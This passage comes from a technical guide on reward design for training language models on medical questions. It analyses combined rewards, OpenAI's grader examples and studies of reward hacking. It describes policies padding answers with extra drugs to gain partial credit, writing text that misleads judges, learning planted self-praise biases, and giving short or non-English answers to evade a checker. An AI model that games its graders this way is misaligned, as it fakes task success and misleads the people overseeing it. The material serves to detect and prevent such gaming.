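| A | kept | 5 | yes | 1.10 | +1.60 |
| B | kept | 4 | yes | 0.90 | +1.19 |
| C | kept | 2 | no | −0.05 | −0.75 |
| D | kept | 1 | no | −0.10 | −0.85 |
| E | broken | 5 | no | 0.10 | −0.44 |
| F | broken | 2 | no | −0.05 | −0.75 |

A now ranks above B. E, the good answer in a broken format, gets the smallest downward push of the four failures. Under the strict gate, it tied with D, the worst answer in the group.

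Tao and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 2,000 problems whose answers were easy to check. The table gives its average scores on four tests with answers that are easy to check and two with answers that are hard to check:

| Reward | Easy to check | Hard to check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward model alone | 56.4 | 54.6 |
| Rule alone | 58.3 | 57.1 |
| HERO | 62.0 | 66.3 |

When the training problems were hard to check, HERO's lead over the better of the two baselines shrank to 1.7 and 2.3 points. Using a reward model ten times as large made little difference.

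HERO also gives each question a weight between 0.5 and 2, with more weight for questions on which the reward model's scores vary widely. The published formula multiplies the reward by this weight. All the responses to a question share the same weight, so GRPO's division by the standard deviation would cancel it. The weight can affect training only if the code applies it after that division or leaves the division out. However, in an ablation, the weighting raised the average on the easy-to-check tests from 60.8 to 62.0.

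When every answer to a question fails, the same division cancels α, so the policy learns only from the reward model's scores. This seems to have helped in mathematics, where ranking the wrong answers was more useful than ranking the right ones. In medicine, relying on those scores would be safe only if the judge can distinguish a nearly right diagnosis from a well-written wrong one.

HERO also depends on correct pass/fail decisions. In a test on 750 responses to hard-to-check problems, the best rule accepted no wrong answers and rejected about 32% of right ones. HERO suits a rule with these errors because a right answer that is rejected can still rank first among the failures. A judge that sometimes accepts wrong diagnoses is a worse fit, since each false pass would earn at least 1 − β.

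### Three medical rewards compared

Published medical rewards differ in how much reward a wrong answer can still receive. CURE-MED uses the three-part sum described above. *MediX-R1* (Mullappilly, Kurpath and colleagues, 2026) sums four terms to train a model that answers questions about medical images. *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?* (Ji, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) multiplies a base reward by a measure of how well the evidence supports the answer.

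| Reward | Most a wrong answer can earn | Least a right answer can earn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CURE-MED | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| MediX-R1 | the weights for format, image type and similar wording | the weight for the judge's verdict |
| Ji and colleagues | 0.83 | 0 or less |

In this comparison, CURE-MED's wrong answers have an accuracy score of 0 and its right answers a score of 1.

In CURE-MED, a right answer in the wrong language but the right format earns 0.70, twice as much as a wrong answer in the right language. That ordering makes sense for a doctor who can have the answer translated, but less sense for a patient who can't read it. If the reward required the right language, an answer in the wrong language would earn nothing.

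The language term had less left to improve than its weight suggests, because a supervised warm-up had already raised the 7-billion-parameter model's use of the right language from 25.4% to 83.5%. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 85.2% and accuracy from 50.0% to 54.4%. Onyame and colleagues tested the warm-up, the reinforcement learning and the order in which they introduced the languages, but not other weights, so there is no evidence that 0.65, 0.30 and 0.05 work better than, say, equal weights.

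**MediX-R1** adds up weighted terms, each worth 0 or 1 before weighting. One term is 1 if a small judge model classifies the final answer as matching the reference. Another is 1 if the two answers have a similarity of at least 0.8 under a medical embedding model, which turns similar texts into similar lists of numbers. The other terms check whether the response follows the format and correctly names the type of image, such as a CT scan or an X-ray.

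The judge and the embedding model both measure correctness, so they should agree in most cases, and their weights then act as one larger weight. When they disagree, the embedding term can give credit for a synonym that the judge rejected, but it may also reward "ventricular tachycardia" when the reference is "supraventricular tachycardia", because the wording is so close. Requiring the judge's approval would remove that risk, but it would also deny credit to synonyms the judge rejects.

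Mullappilly and colleagues chose their weights through ablations, keeping the format weight small and fixed. They report that the combined reward made training more stable than single signals did. Their 8-billion-parameter model averaged 68.8% on 17 medical tests, slightly ahead of MedGemma, a 27-billion-parameter medical model from Google, which scored 68.4%. The models differ in much more than the reward, so this comparison is weak evidence about the choice of terms.

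**The biomedical checker.** Ji and colleagues train a model that searches medical texts before it answers. A checker divides the answer into separate claims and decides whether the retrieved passages support each claim, contradict it or do neither. The reward is

R = base × (1 + φ) + penalty

where φ runs from −1 for an answer that the passages contradict to +1 for one that they fully support. The penalty is −0.5 for a missing answer tag and −0.3 for an answer under 50 characters. Full support doubles the base reward, and full contradiction cancels it.

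Ji and colleagues chose multiplication so that good evidence couldn't make up for a wrong answer. That works only if a wrong answer has a base reward of zero, and here it doesn't. Exact match with the reference makes up 58% of the base, word overlap 25% and length 17%. A wrong answer of at least 80 characters gets 0.17 for its length alone, or 0.33 if the passages support everything in it. Word overlap can raise the 0.33 to as much as 0.83. A right answer that the passages contradict gets zero.

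In practice, length probably counted for even more. The model's answers were 200–400 characters long and the references more than 500, so exact matches must have been very rare. Without an exact match, the average overlap score before training, 0.19, gives a base of about 0.21, of which 0.17 comes from length. Full support from the checker adds another 0.21, while raising the overlap score by 50% adds only about 0.02 to the base. So although the formula is written as a condition on correctness, the reward mostly measured whether the checker approved.

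The experiments compared several checkers, one of which labeled over 97% of claims as neither supported nor contradicted. This left φ close to zero and the reward close to the base alone. The model trained with that checker scored 0.599 on BERTScore, which measures similarity in meaning to the reference answers. The score was 0.600 with a small medical classifier as the checker and 0.591 with GPT-4o-mini.

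Ji and colleagues conclude that a moderate signal trains a better model than a strong one. But the model trained with a moderate signal scored only 0.001 higher than the one trained with almost no signal, so these scores give no reason to think that the multiplier improved the answers.

GPT-4o-mini's lower score came with obvious gaming. The policy first gave very short answers with a single safe claim, then searched less, and finally wrote in languages other than English, which the checker's prompt didn't cover. The score recovered to 0.601 with the penalty for short answers, an English requirement, and a limit on searches and checks, set by the question's difficulty. Ji and colleagues kept the multiplier's strength at 1 throughout, so they didn't test whether a weaker one would have prevented the gaming.

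### Checking a combined reward before training

Two simple checks would expose most of these problems. The first is to list responses that should never win, such as a fluent wrong diagnosis or a right one in a language the patient can't read, and compare the reward each would earn with that of an acceptable response. This takes a few minutes and would have revealed both the reward of 0.2 for a broken tool and the reward of 0.33 or more for a wrong but well-supported answer.

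The other is to sample a few hundred groups from the policy, score every term separately, and multiply each term's weight by its standard deviation within each group to estimate its influence. If language or length has more influence than correctness in most groups, lowering its weight may not be enough, and it is safer to use a condition instead. The calculation should be repeated during training, because a term loses its influence once every response satisfies it, and another term then becomes the most influential.

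## A clinical example: three graders for one-phrase answers

OpenAI's *Exploring Model Graders for Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025), a guide for customers of the company's training service, describes three attempts at a reward for one medical task. The policy, a small reasoning model called o4-mini, read a short description of a patient and had to answer a question about the case with "exactly one phrase". OpenAI picked 100 cases for training and 100 for testing from the open-ended exam questions that Chen and colleagues made for HuatuoGPT-o1.

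OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, the main guide to the service, uses the word "grader" for a reward function.

OpenAI closed the service to new customers in May 2026, and its remaining active customers can start training jobs only until January 6, 2027. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for o4-mini, including the versions that customers trained. But the three graders' failures would be just as likely with a newer model.

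### Comparing strings

The first attempt used no judge. Code compared the answer with the reference:

R = 0.85 × fuzzy match + 0.15 × exact match

The fuzzy match runs from 0 to 1 and measures how many letters two phrases share, ignoring capitals, punctuation and the order of the words. The exact match is 1 only if the two strings are identical, capitals included. (The prompt asked for lowercase but gave "Toxoplasma encephalitis" as an example of a standard name, so a policy that copied its style would have lost the 0.15.)

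These are some of the scores that o4-mini's answers received before training:

| Answer | Reference | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| enveloped double stranded linear dna virus | double-stranded, enveloped dna virus | 0.85 |
| gallstone ileus | gall stone ileus | 0.82 |
| hypopituitarism | pituitary adenoma | 0.48 |
| acute rheumatic fever | postinfectious glomerulonephritis | 0.22 |
| amygdala | hippocampus | 0.18 |

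The reward stagnated during training. OpenAI says only that the signal wasn't rich enough, but the scores suggest why. "Gallstone ileus" is the right answer, but it scored 0.82, and the policy could raise that to 1 only by happening to write "gall stone" with a space, as the reference did. The wrong answer "hypopituitarism" got 0.48 because it shares many letters with the reference, "pituitary adenoma", a tumor that can cause it. The same formula gives 0.55 to "carotid duplex ultrasound" when the reference is "carotid doppler", although these are nearly the same test. So the gap between two spellings of one diagnosis (0.18) can be larger than the gap between a good answer and a wrong one (0.07).

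The fuzzy match also gives full marks whenever every word of one phrase occurs in the other. In the first row of the table, the single word "virus" would have scored 0.85, the same as the detailed answer. A policy that learned to be more specific would often have received no extra reward.

### A judge that adds up points

OpenAI then switched to a judge, GPT-4.1, which compared the answer with the reference and added up points:

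| What the judge finds | Points |
| --- | --- |
| Exact match | +0.15 |
| Clinical synonym | +0.35 |
| Same disease family | +0.35 |
| Some shared words | +0.15 |
| Completely unrelated | −0.10 |

Scores soon rose, sometimes by 20 to 30 percentage points, but the answers had not become more accurate. The policy was padding them with synonyms, doses and treatment plans. When the reference answer was "aspirin", it wrote "chewable aspirin 325 mg stat plus nitroglycerin" and more. When the reference answer was "continue unfractionated heparin", it added an instruction to start warfarin, the length of time to give both drugs, and the blood test result to aim for.

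Extra text could add points under this scheme and was unlikely to lose any, since the only deduction was for an answer unrelated to the reference. Suppose the policy is choosing between heparin and warfarin, which are both blood thinners. Naming only the right drug earns 1.00 if the judge awards all four kinds of points, and naming only the wrong one earns 0.35 for belonging to the same family. Naming both loses the points for an exact match but can still earn the other 0.85. At 0.85, naming both has a higher expected score than naming one whenever the policy's preferred drug has less than a 77% chance of being right.

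OpenAI attributes the rise to inflated word similarity. That can't be the whole explanation if the judge followed its instructions, because shared words were worth only 0.15 and a padded answer isn't an exact match. A rise of 20 to 30 points must usually have included points for a synonym or for the disease family, which the policy could get by naming more drugs and conditions.

The judge also could not detect that the answers were too long, because its input contained the reference and the policy's answer but not the question or the instruction to give one phrase.

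### Six levels of closeness

For the final grader, OpenAI kept GPT-4.1 as the judge but had it place each answer on one of six levels of clinical closeness. The level determines 90% of the score and similarity of spelling the other 10%:

R = 0.90 × closeness + 0.10 × spelling

An answer loses 0.05 if the reference contains one of nine listed words, such as "acute", "chronic" or "left", and the answer doesn't. An unrelated answer always gets 0. Since spelling similarity runs from 0 to 1, each level covers a range of 0.10:

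| Level | Closeness | Score | Score if a listed word is missing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Same concept or accepted synonym | 1.00 | 0.900–1.000 | 0.850–0.950 |
| 2. Same concept, harmless difference in a modifier | 0.85 | 0.765–0.865 | 0.715–0.815 |
| 3. Same family, wrong subtype | 0.45 | 0.405–0.505 | 0.355–0.455 |
| 4. Same organ system, different disease | 0.30 | 0.270–0.370 | 0.220–0.320 |
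| 5. Some overlap in mechanism | 0.10 | 0.090–0.190 | 0.040–0.140 |
| 6. Unrelated | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This order is much better than the string grader's. Spelling can no longer raise an answer to the next level, and a wrong subtype scores about half as much as the right concept.

The instructions contradict themselves, though. The definition of level 2 uses "acute" and "left" as examples of harmless modifiers, but the list for the 0.05 penalty includes them as clinically critical. One of the seven worked examples in the judge's prompt scores the answer "pancreatitis" against the reference "acute pancreatitis" at 0.843 (0.90 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.78). The answer omits "acute", so the penalty applies and the score should be 0.793. A judge that learned from this example would ignore the penalty.

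Another example places "riboflavin deficiency" on level 2 when the reference is "riboflavin", because both refer to the same vitamin. That is fair if the question was which vitamin the patient lacks, but if it was what to give the patient, the answer names the problem instead of the treatment. The judge can't distinguish these cases because it isn't given the question.

GPT-4.1 also had to estimate the spelling similarity, which code could have calculated exactly. The examples give 0.82 for "valproate" and "valproic acid", but the edit-distance formula named in the prompt gives 0.54. This error changes the final score by less than 0.03, so it matters only when the answers in a group are otherwise equal.

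A larger gap is that no level or example covers an answer that names two drugs. If the judge put the heparin-and-warfarin answer on level 1 and half of its text matched the reference, the answer would earn 0.95. Warfarin alone, on level 3, would earn about 0.43. Any policy less than 91% sure of the right drug would then earn a higher reward on average by naming both, so the incentive to do so would be stronger than before. The judge might be stricter, but the prompt doesn't require it to be.

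### What the threshold of 0.75 does

The judge's pass threshold is 0.75. Without the penalty, this falls between levels 2 and 3, so an answer with the right concept passes and one with the wrong subtype fails. With the penalty, a level 2 answer fails if its spelling similarity is below 0.35, which could happen if it uses a different name for the disease and also omits "acute".

The threshold almost certainly had no effect on training. OpenAI's reference for training jobs lists a model grader's input, model, name, type, score range and sampling options, but no pass threshold. The threshold appears only in OpenAI's *Create eval*, where the same grader is part of an evaluation. OpenAI's *Alpha* documents a command for testing a training grader, and that command returns a numerical reward without a pass or fail. A training exercise from Microsoft, which offered a version of the same service,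 uses the threshold to report the percentage of answers that pass.

OpenAI's *Graders* makes this slightly less clear by including the threshold in a template meant for both uses, but it also describes the judge's numeric result as the reward value. None of these documents says outright that training ignores the threshold, but together they strongly suggest it.

So the policy trained on the full score, including the partial credit for wrong answers on levels 3 to 5.

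This was deliberate. OpenAI advises developers to "produce a smooth score, not a pass/fail stamp", so that training can pick up small improvements. The advice makes most sense when complete success is rare. When Ahmadi and colleagues applied several rewards to the same 6,000 answers to heart questions, a pass/fail reward was above zero for only 21 answers, while their hybrid reward was above zero for 62% of them. But those answers had to satisfy a whole rubric to pass. In the one-phrase task, 16 of o4-mini's 100 first answers to the training questions matched the reference exactly, and more must have been correct but worded differently. A pass/fail reward would have given the model some successes to learn from, but OpenAI didn't try one.

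Smoothness alone was clearly not enough, since the string grader's scores were finely graded too.

### About 0.67 before and 0.72 after

OpenAI tested the trained model, the original o4-mini and the larger o3 on the 100 test questions, three times each. The six-level judge scored the answers:

| Model | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average | Reasoning tokens per answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
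| o4-mini before training | 0.675 | 0.676 | 0.649 | 0.667 | 424 |
| o4-mini after training | 0.721 | 0.713 | 0.724 | 0.719 | 1,820 |
| o3 | 0.649 | 0.672 | 0.714 | 0.678 | 353 |

OpenAI describes the difference as an accuracy boost of about five points, but 0.72 is an average score, not the share of correct answers. The whole gain could have come from 11 answers that rose from the wrong subtype to the right concept, or from 39 answers that rose from level 4 to level 3 with no additional correct diagnoses. The guide doesn't report the share of answers that scored at least 0.75, which would help distinguish these cases.

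The same judge, GPT-4.1, supplied the reward and scored the test. If the policy had learned to give answers that GPT-4.1 would score highly but a doctor wouldn't, the test score would still have risen. OpenAI's *Graders* recommends comparing a judge's scores with those of human experts for this reason. OpenAI used o3 in place of medical experts to check the judge, and the guide warns that a real project needs expert review.

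The gain is also small for a test of this size. Without any training, o3's score varied by more than six points from run to run. Averaging over repeated runs reduces this variation, but all three runs used the same 100 questions, and a different 100 could give another result. The trained model used more than four times as many reasoning tokens as the original. OpenAI kept the reasoning setting at medium throughout, so we don't know whether the original model would have done as well if it had reasoned for longer.

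Another problem with the evidence for better medical reasoning is that the scores appear to come from the old string grader. OpenAI bases its claim on a chart in which some answers seem to move from the 0.4–0.5 range to 0.5–0.6. The guide lists some of the trained model's scores next to the chart. "Carotid duplex ultrasound" has 0.5525, exactly what the string formula gives, and another answer has 0.5037037, although the six-level judge rounds to three decimals.

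If that is right, the top bar of the chart counts exact matches, because no other answer can score above 0.85 under the string grader. The count fell from 24 before training to 20 after. The trained model may have given the same diagnoses in more words, so the drop isn't evidence that it got worse at medicine, but the chart can't show that its reasoning improved either.

### A format rule that would have stopped the padding

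Some padding remained under the final grader. For one question with the reference answer "acute rheumatic fever", the trained model named the right disease, then added the infection that led to it and the type of immune reaction involved. If the judge put this 14-word answer on level 1, it would score about 0.92. As long as the level stays the same, extra text can lower the score by at most the 0.10 for spelling.

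The prompt already contained the rule that was needed, but no grader enforced it. A fixed word limit wouldn't work, because one of the references is itself 15 words long. The limit could instead depend on the reference, for example by allowing twice as many words plus two. The columns below count words, and the answers come from the second and third training runs:

| Answer | Length | Reference | Limit | Result |
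| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aspirin with a dose and nitroglycerin | 7 or more | 1 | 4 | fails |
| Heparin with warfarin and a target | 20 | 3 | 8 | fails |
| Acute rheumatic fever with its causes | 14 | 3 | 8 | fails |
| beta-lactamase production leading to enzymatic inactivation of ampicillin | 8 | 4 | 10 | passes |
| carotid duplex ultrasound | 3 | 2 | 6 | passes |
| under fixation due to insufficient fixation time | 7 | 2 | 6 | fails |

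The last answer is a reasonable match for "incomplete fixation" but fails the length limit by one word, so developers should try the limit on real answers before training. A length limit also lets through short lists such as "aspirin or heparin". A second check could reject answers containing "and", "or" or "plus" unless the reference contains the same word.

Developers could use the two checks as a format gate on the judge's score. OpenAI's service would have allowed this, since it lets developers multiply a judge's score by the result of their own code. The gate would have lowered few scores at the start of training, because o4-mini was already giving mostly short answers.

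A gentler version reduces the reward in proportion to the excess. Researchers training a model to name the emotions in a video ran into the same kind of padding, since extra emotion words raised the chance of a match and synonyms cost nothing. *AffectGPT-R1* (2025) multiplies the accuracy reward by 1 if the response has no more emotion words than the reference, and otherwise by

1 / (excess words + 1)

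*AffectGPT-RL* (2026) also multiplies accuracy by a length penalty. Counting every word of a clinical phrase would be too harsh, because it would halve the reward for "carotid duplex ultrasound". Counting separate answers works better. Naming both heparin and warfarin would then earn at most half of the judge's score, which is less than the policy would earn on average by guessing one.

The more recent *Ontology Concept Overlap as a Training Signal* (2026) uses a reward for open-ended medical questions that combines a judge's score with a penalty of this kind, for padding and repetition. It compares the medical concepts in the answer and the reference rather than their spelling, using a database that gives all synonyms of a concept the same code. "Gallstone ileus" and "gall stone ileus" should therefore count as the same answer.

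## How gaming shows during training, and what reduces it

The second of OpenAI's graders gave increasingly high scores to answers that were only getting longer. The reward curve looks much the same whether a policy is improving or exploiting a flaw in the judge, so developers also need a measurement that training doesn't optimize.

### Two judges on the same responses

The main test uses a fixed set of questions from outside the training data. Every 20 steps, the policy answers them, and both the judge that supplies the reward and a stronger judge from another model family grade the answers. The stronger judge costs too much to use on every training response, but is affordable for a few hundred answers at each test.

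Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, ran this test with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, as the reference or "gold" judge. They trained Qwen3 models on medical and science rubrics and tested them on HealthBench-Hard and on ResearchQA, a set of research questions. These are their four measures, with averages for the 8-billion-parameter model late in training:

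| Measure | Definition | Medical | Science |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gold score | The reference judge's score | 28.2% | 50.4% |
| Proxy–gold gap | The training judge's score minus the gold score | 40.3 points | 37.2 points |
| Overclaim fraction | Share of criteria that only the training judge accepts | 40.4% | 37.3% |
| In-domain reward | The training judge's score on the training task, with the full rubric | 98.0% | 94.8% |

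A large gap between the training judge's score and the gold score is weak evidence of gaming, because a lenient judge produces a gap from the start. In the medical run, it was already 29 points early on. A gold score that falls while the training judge's score rises is stronger evidence. Both scores in the medical run rose until about step 240, when the gold score peaked at 31.2%. The gold score then fell while the training judge's score climbed to 72%, and the gap reached 44 points. In the science run, the gold score fell 21.5 points between its peak and step 600.

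If the training judge were too lenient by a constant amount, all its scores would be higher, but the reference judge's scores would not fall. They could fall if the reference judge became harsher as the policy's style changed, so Yang and colleagues also looked at the text. Answers from late in training consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, which points to gaming.

### When both curves rise and the answers are bad

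Divergence between the training judge's scores and the reference judge's scores is stronger evidence of gaming than agreement is evidence against it. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small judges to imitate the scores and reasoning of a larger model, gpt-oss-120b. They then trained policies with the small judges and used the larger model as the reference judge. When the small judges reasoned before scoring, the policies' scores from both judges kept rising during training.

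The researchers read 100 answers from one of these policies and found that it had stopped doing the tasks and was writing text that misled the judge. Rewriting the large judge's instructions to target the trick didn't help. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which chose this 8-billion-parameter policy's creative writing over Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time.

The reference was unusually easy to fool here, since the training judge had learned from it and probably shared its blind spots. OpenAI made both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1, so the experiment doesn't show whether a judge from another company would have been harder to fool. The one clue in the curves was that the reference score rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then jumped. A sudden jump like that is a reason to read the answers before trusting the score.

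### Scale AI's study: when the judge is at fault

The most detailed study of this problem in medicine and science is *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), from the data company Scale AI. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model four times, once with each of two judges in each field. They compared the judges with a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on a sample of the original model's answers. The weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. The stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92.1% in both fields.

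With the weaker judge, the training reward rose sharply in both fields, but the panel's score improved much less and then leveled off. To see what the policy was learning, the researchers looked only at criteria that the training judge had newly accepted since the last check, 25 steps earlier:

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel members reject / weight of all new credits

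| Training judge | Medical | Science |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise with the weaker judge in medicine.

This rate can rise without any new gaming. Suppose random judge errors add 30 wrong credits between checks throughout the run. If the policy also makes 47 real gains between checks, 39% of the new credits are wrong. If it later makes only 16, 65% are wrong. So some of the increase may be due to slowing real progress. HealthBench scores give firmer evidence of harm. The medical policy trained with the weaker judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the stronger judge was still improving at the end.

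Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrong credits by cause. The examples here are invented, for the rubric about the man with chest pain:

| Error | Share | Criterion | What the response does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compound criterion only partly met | 36.0% | Says to call an ambulance and not to let him drive | Mentions only the ambulance |
| Implied content counted as stated | 34.6% | Explains why waiting is dangerous | Says "call now" and gives no reason |
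| Loose match | 29.4% | Names a heart attack as a likely cause | Discusses "heart problems" |

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both models and barely changed during training. (GPT-5.4 described the cause of each error and was also part of the panel, so the categories partly reflect its judgments.) In the largest group, 32.9% of the errors, the criterion joined two requirements with "and" but the response met only one. Developers can prevent many of these errors by splitting such criteria in two before training.

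The study also offers a warning sign that needs no outside judge. The researchers put the rubric in the policy's own prompt, sampled ten answers o per question, and computed how likely the policy was to write each one with and without the rubric:

Δ = average of [log P(o | question) − log P(o | question and rubric)], per token

Δ is normally negative, and it approaches zero as what the policy writes without seeing the rubric becomes more like what it would write with it. In all four runs, Δ closely followed the panel's score, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. The training reward peaked at or near the end of every run, so it was no help in deciding when to stop. But Δ measures how well the policy has learned the rubric, so it probably can't be used to detect a bad rubric.

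### When the rubric is at fault

Mahmoud and colleagues found that problem in the medical run with the stronger judge. They asked the panel to compare the trained model's answers with the original model's. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but the same three judges preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't have it.

On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance, 2.91 for conciseness and 1.02 for overall quality. The rubrics help explain this, because about 90.2% of their weight rewards a response for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Only 8.6% depends on the response being correct or leaving something out.

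During training, the share of "contains" criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, which added roughly 13 points of reward. The share of other criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%, which subtracted about 0.2 points. Failing all of those other criteria would have subtracted only about 4 points, so the total reward would still have risen. Answers grew longer and contained more claims, including more false ones.

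The evidence that the weights caused this is only correlational, since nobody retrained the model with different ones. Clinicians, who might have settled which answers were better, didn't take part in these comparisons. Still, the result separates two faults that need different fixes. The training judge is at fault if strong judges reject the credits it gave. If they confirm the credits but prefer the old answers when they judge without the rubric, the rubric is at fault, and a better training judge will only apply it more faithfully.

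It also limits what a benchmark can reveal. This policy's HealthBench score was still rising when training ended, but HealthBench also grades with rubrics, and 76.1% of their weight rewards responses for including something.

### Planting a bias to see when hacking begins

In an ordinary run, nobody knows which biases the judge has or when the policy found them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a test environment called CHERRL in which both are known. One judge grades normally, and another checks only for a planted feature:

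R = normal score + 0.5 × b

where b is 1 if the response has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. The features were certain words, phrases of blessing, praise for the response itself, and a particular layout. Each was the target of one run on medical conversations and one on instruction following, with a 4-billion-parameter policy.

The onset of hacking is the first step at which two things are true: the total reward has pulled away from the normal score, and the feature is common among high-scoring responses. Because any cutoff is arbitrary, the researchers tried 12 pairs of cutoffs and took the most frequent result. Six of the eight runs showed hacking:

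| Task | Planted feature | Onset (step) | Odds ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medical | Blessings | 68 | 1.02 |
| Medical | Certain words | 91 | 0.91 |
| Instructions | Certain words | 116 | 1.09 |
| Instructions | Layout | 301 | 0.86 |
| Medical | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |

The odds ratio is the odds that a good response has the feature divided by the odds that a poor one does, measured over the first 60 steps, before any hacking. Self-praise was more common in poor responses, so training for quality at first reduced it, and the policy took much longer to learn that it raised the reward. The results of Egashira and colleagues' "python" and "Certainly" experiments also depended on whether a trigger tended to appear with right answers. There were only six runs, and the pattern leaves out the two that never showed hacking, perhaps because the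 feature was too rare for the policy to find by chance.

Once hacking began, it usually spread fast. In five of the six runs, the feature became at least 40 percentage points more common within 100 steps. The layout spread more slowly, probably because it was hard for the model to produce. When asked for it directly, the original model produced it only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

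Training with the self-praise bonus lowered the medical model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 36.1, while training without a planted bias raised it to 47.4. This kind of damage was easy to miss. On Arena-Hard, a general test that uses a language model as the judge, the self-praising model from the instruction task scored 10.5, slightly above the original model's 10.3.

Wang and colleagues also built an agent that searches training logs for the point where hacking began. It has access to the prompts, rubrics, responses and total scores, and compares early responses with late ones. Its estimates were off by an average of 20 steps, while simpler monitors that read responses one step at a time missed hacking in three of the six runs. All six runs contained hacking, so the test didn't measure how often the agent raises false alarms.

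### Predicting the first loophole

Developers can also estimate before training which fault the policy will find first. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine a test of the judge with a test of the policy:

exposure = responses per step × share with the flaw × share of those that the judge accepts

Suppose a step has 512 responses. If 4% are vague diagnoses and the judge accepts 30% of those, vague diagnoses receive about six rewards per step. If 0.1% contain an empty stock phrase and the judge accepts 90% of those, responses with the phrase receive about one reward every two steps. The policy is therefore likely to exploit vagueness first, even though testing the judge alone would flag the phrase as the worse fault.

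Exploitation occurred in 12 of the study's 36 main runs. The policy exploited the flaw with the highest exposure first in all 12, but the flaw that the judge accepted most often came first in only six. Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where a lone false pass gets a large advantage. The study used one small policy and mathematics problems with whole-number answers. The flaws were also so rare in the original model that the researchers first had to teach the model to produce them, so the method has yet to be tested on flaws that arise naturally.

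### Stronger judges

In Scale AI's runs, a better judge removed most of the wrong credits. It also cut the loss of overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. But the original models' answers were still rated better than the trained models' when judged without the rubric.

Using a larger judge doesn't seem to be enough to prevent reward hacking. When Liu and colleagues used judges that give a score without reasoning, larger ones delayed the hacking and let performance peak higher, but every run ended in hacking, even with a 14-billion-parameter judge. Giving that judge a rubric for each prompt didn't prevent it, and neither did a penalty for moving away from the original model.

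Plesner and colleagues found that a cheap judge was good enough in medical runs of about 100 rounds. In the medical runs with GPT-4o-mini, scores on outside questions began to fall only after 200 steps or more. A cheap judge may therefore be fine for a short run but harmful in a long one.

### Dropping criteria at random

Rubric Dropout makes the target harder to exploit by changing it at every step. The training code ignores a random share of the criteria, always keeping at least three:

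R = Σ mⱼwⱼcⱼ / Σ mⱼwⱼ

where mⱼ is 1 for a criterion that stays in and 0 for one that drops out. All responses to a prompt must lose the same criteria, or their rewards would no longer be comparable. The judge still marks the full rubric in one call, so the method costs nothing extra.

Dropout makes the reward noisier for a response whose lead comes from one criterion than for a response with the same lead spread evenly across several. Suppose two responses are both 0.4 ahead of their group's average, one through a single criterion and the other through four criteria worth 0.1 each. With independent 50% dropout, before any normalization, both have an average lead of 0.2, but the standard deviation is 0.2 for the first and 0.1 for the second. Yang and colleagues suggest that the extra noise slows the learning of narrow tricks, but they present this as intuition and haven't shown that it explains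 their results.

The table gives gold scores. "Late" means the average over steps 400 to 600.

| Policy and field | No dropout, best | No dropout, late | 30% dropout, late | 50% dropout, late |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8B, medical | 31.2 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B, science | 67.5 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, medical | 27.9 | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4B, science | 63.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
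| 1.7B, medical | 19.8 | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B, science | 50.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout slowed the decline in nearly every case, and the in-domain reward stayed about the same. But in every row, the best checkpoint without dropout beats the late average with dropout, usually by a wide margin. Picking the best of about 30 checkpoints inflates the score slightly, but not by 10 points. Stopping at the right time helps more than dropout, which is most useful when developers can't tell exactly when to stop.

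In a sweep on the medical task, dropout rates from 20% to 50% did at least as well as no dropout, and 60% did slightly worse. Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method, because 50% dropout removes both criteria in a pair only a quarter of the time. Dropping similar criteria together removes both half the time, and this improved gold scores further in both fields and at every model size.

The opposite approach, giving more weight to the criteria on which a group's responses differ most, lowered the late medical score from 28.2 to 27.0. It may concentrate the reward on the criteria that the policy is learning to game. Most of these comparisons use one run per setting, so differences of a point or two are weak evidence.

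Dropout should never remove a criterion with a veto, although the experiments didn't test this exception. In a medical rubric, 50% dropout would otherwise remove the criterion about calling an ambulance from half of the updates.

### Repairing the rubric beforehand

Dropout can't add a criterion that nobody wrote. RubricArmor, which Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) introduce in *Rubric Armor*, looks for missing criteria before training by attacking the rubric:

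1. A language model writes a response that should pass every criterion despite a serious defect.
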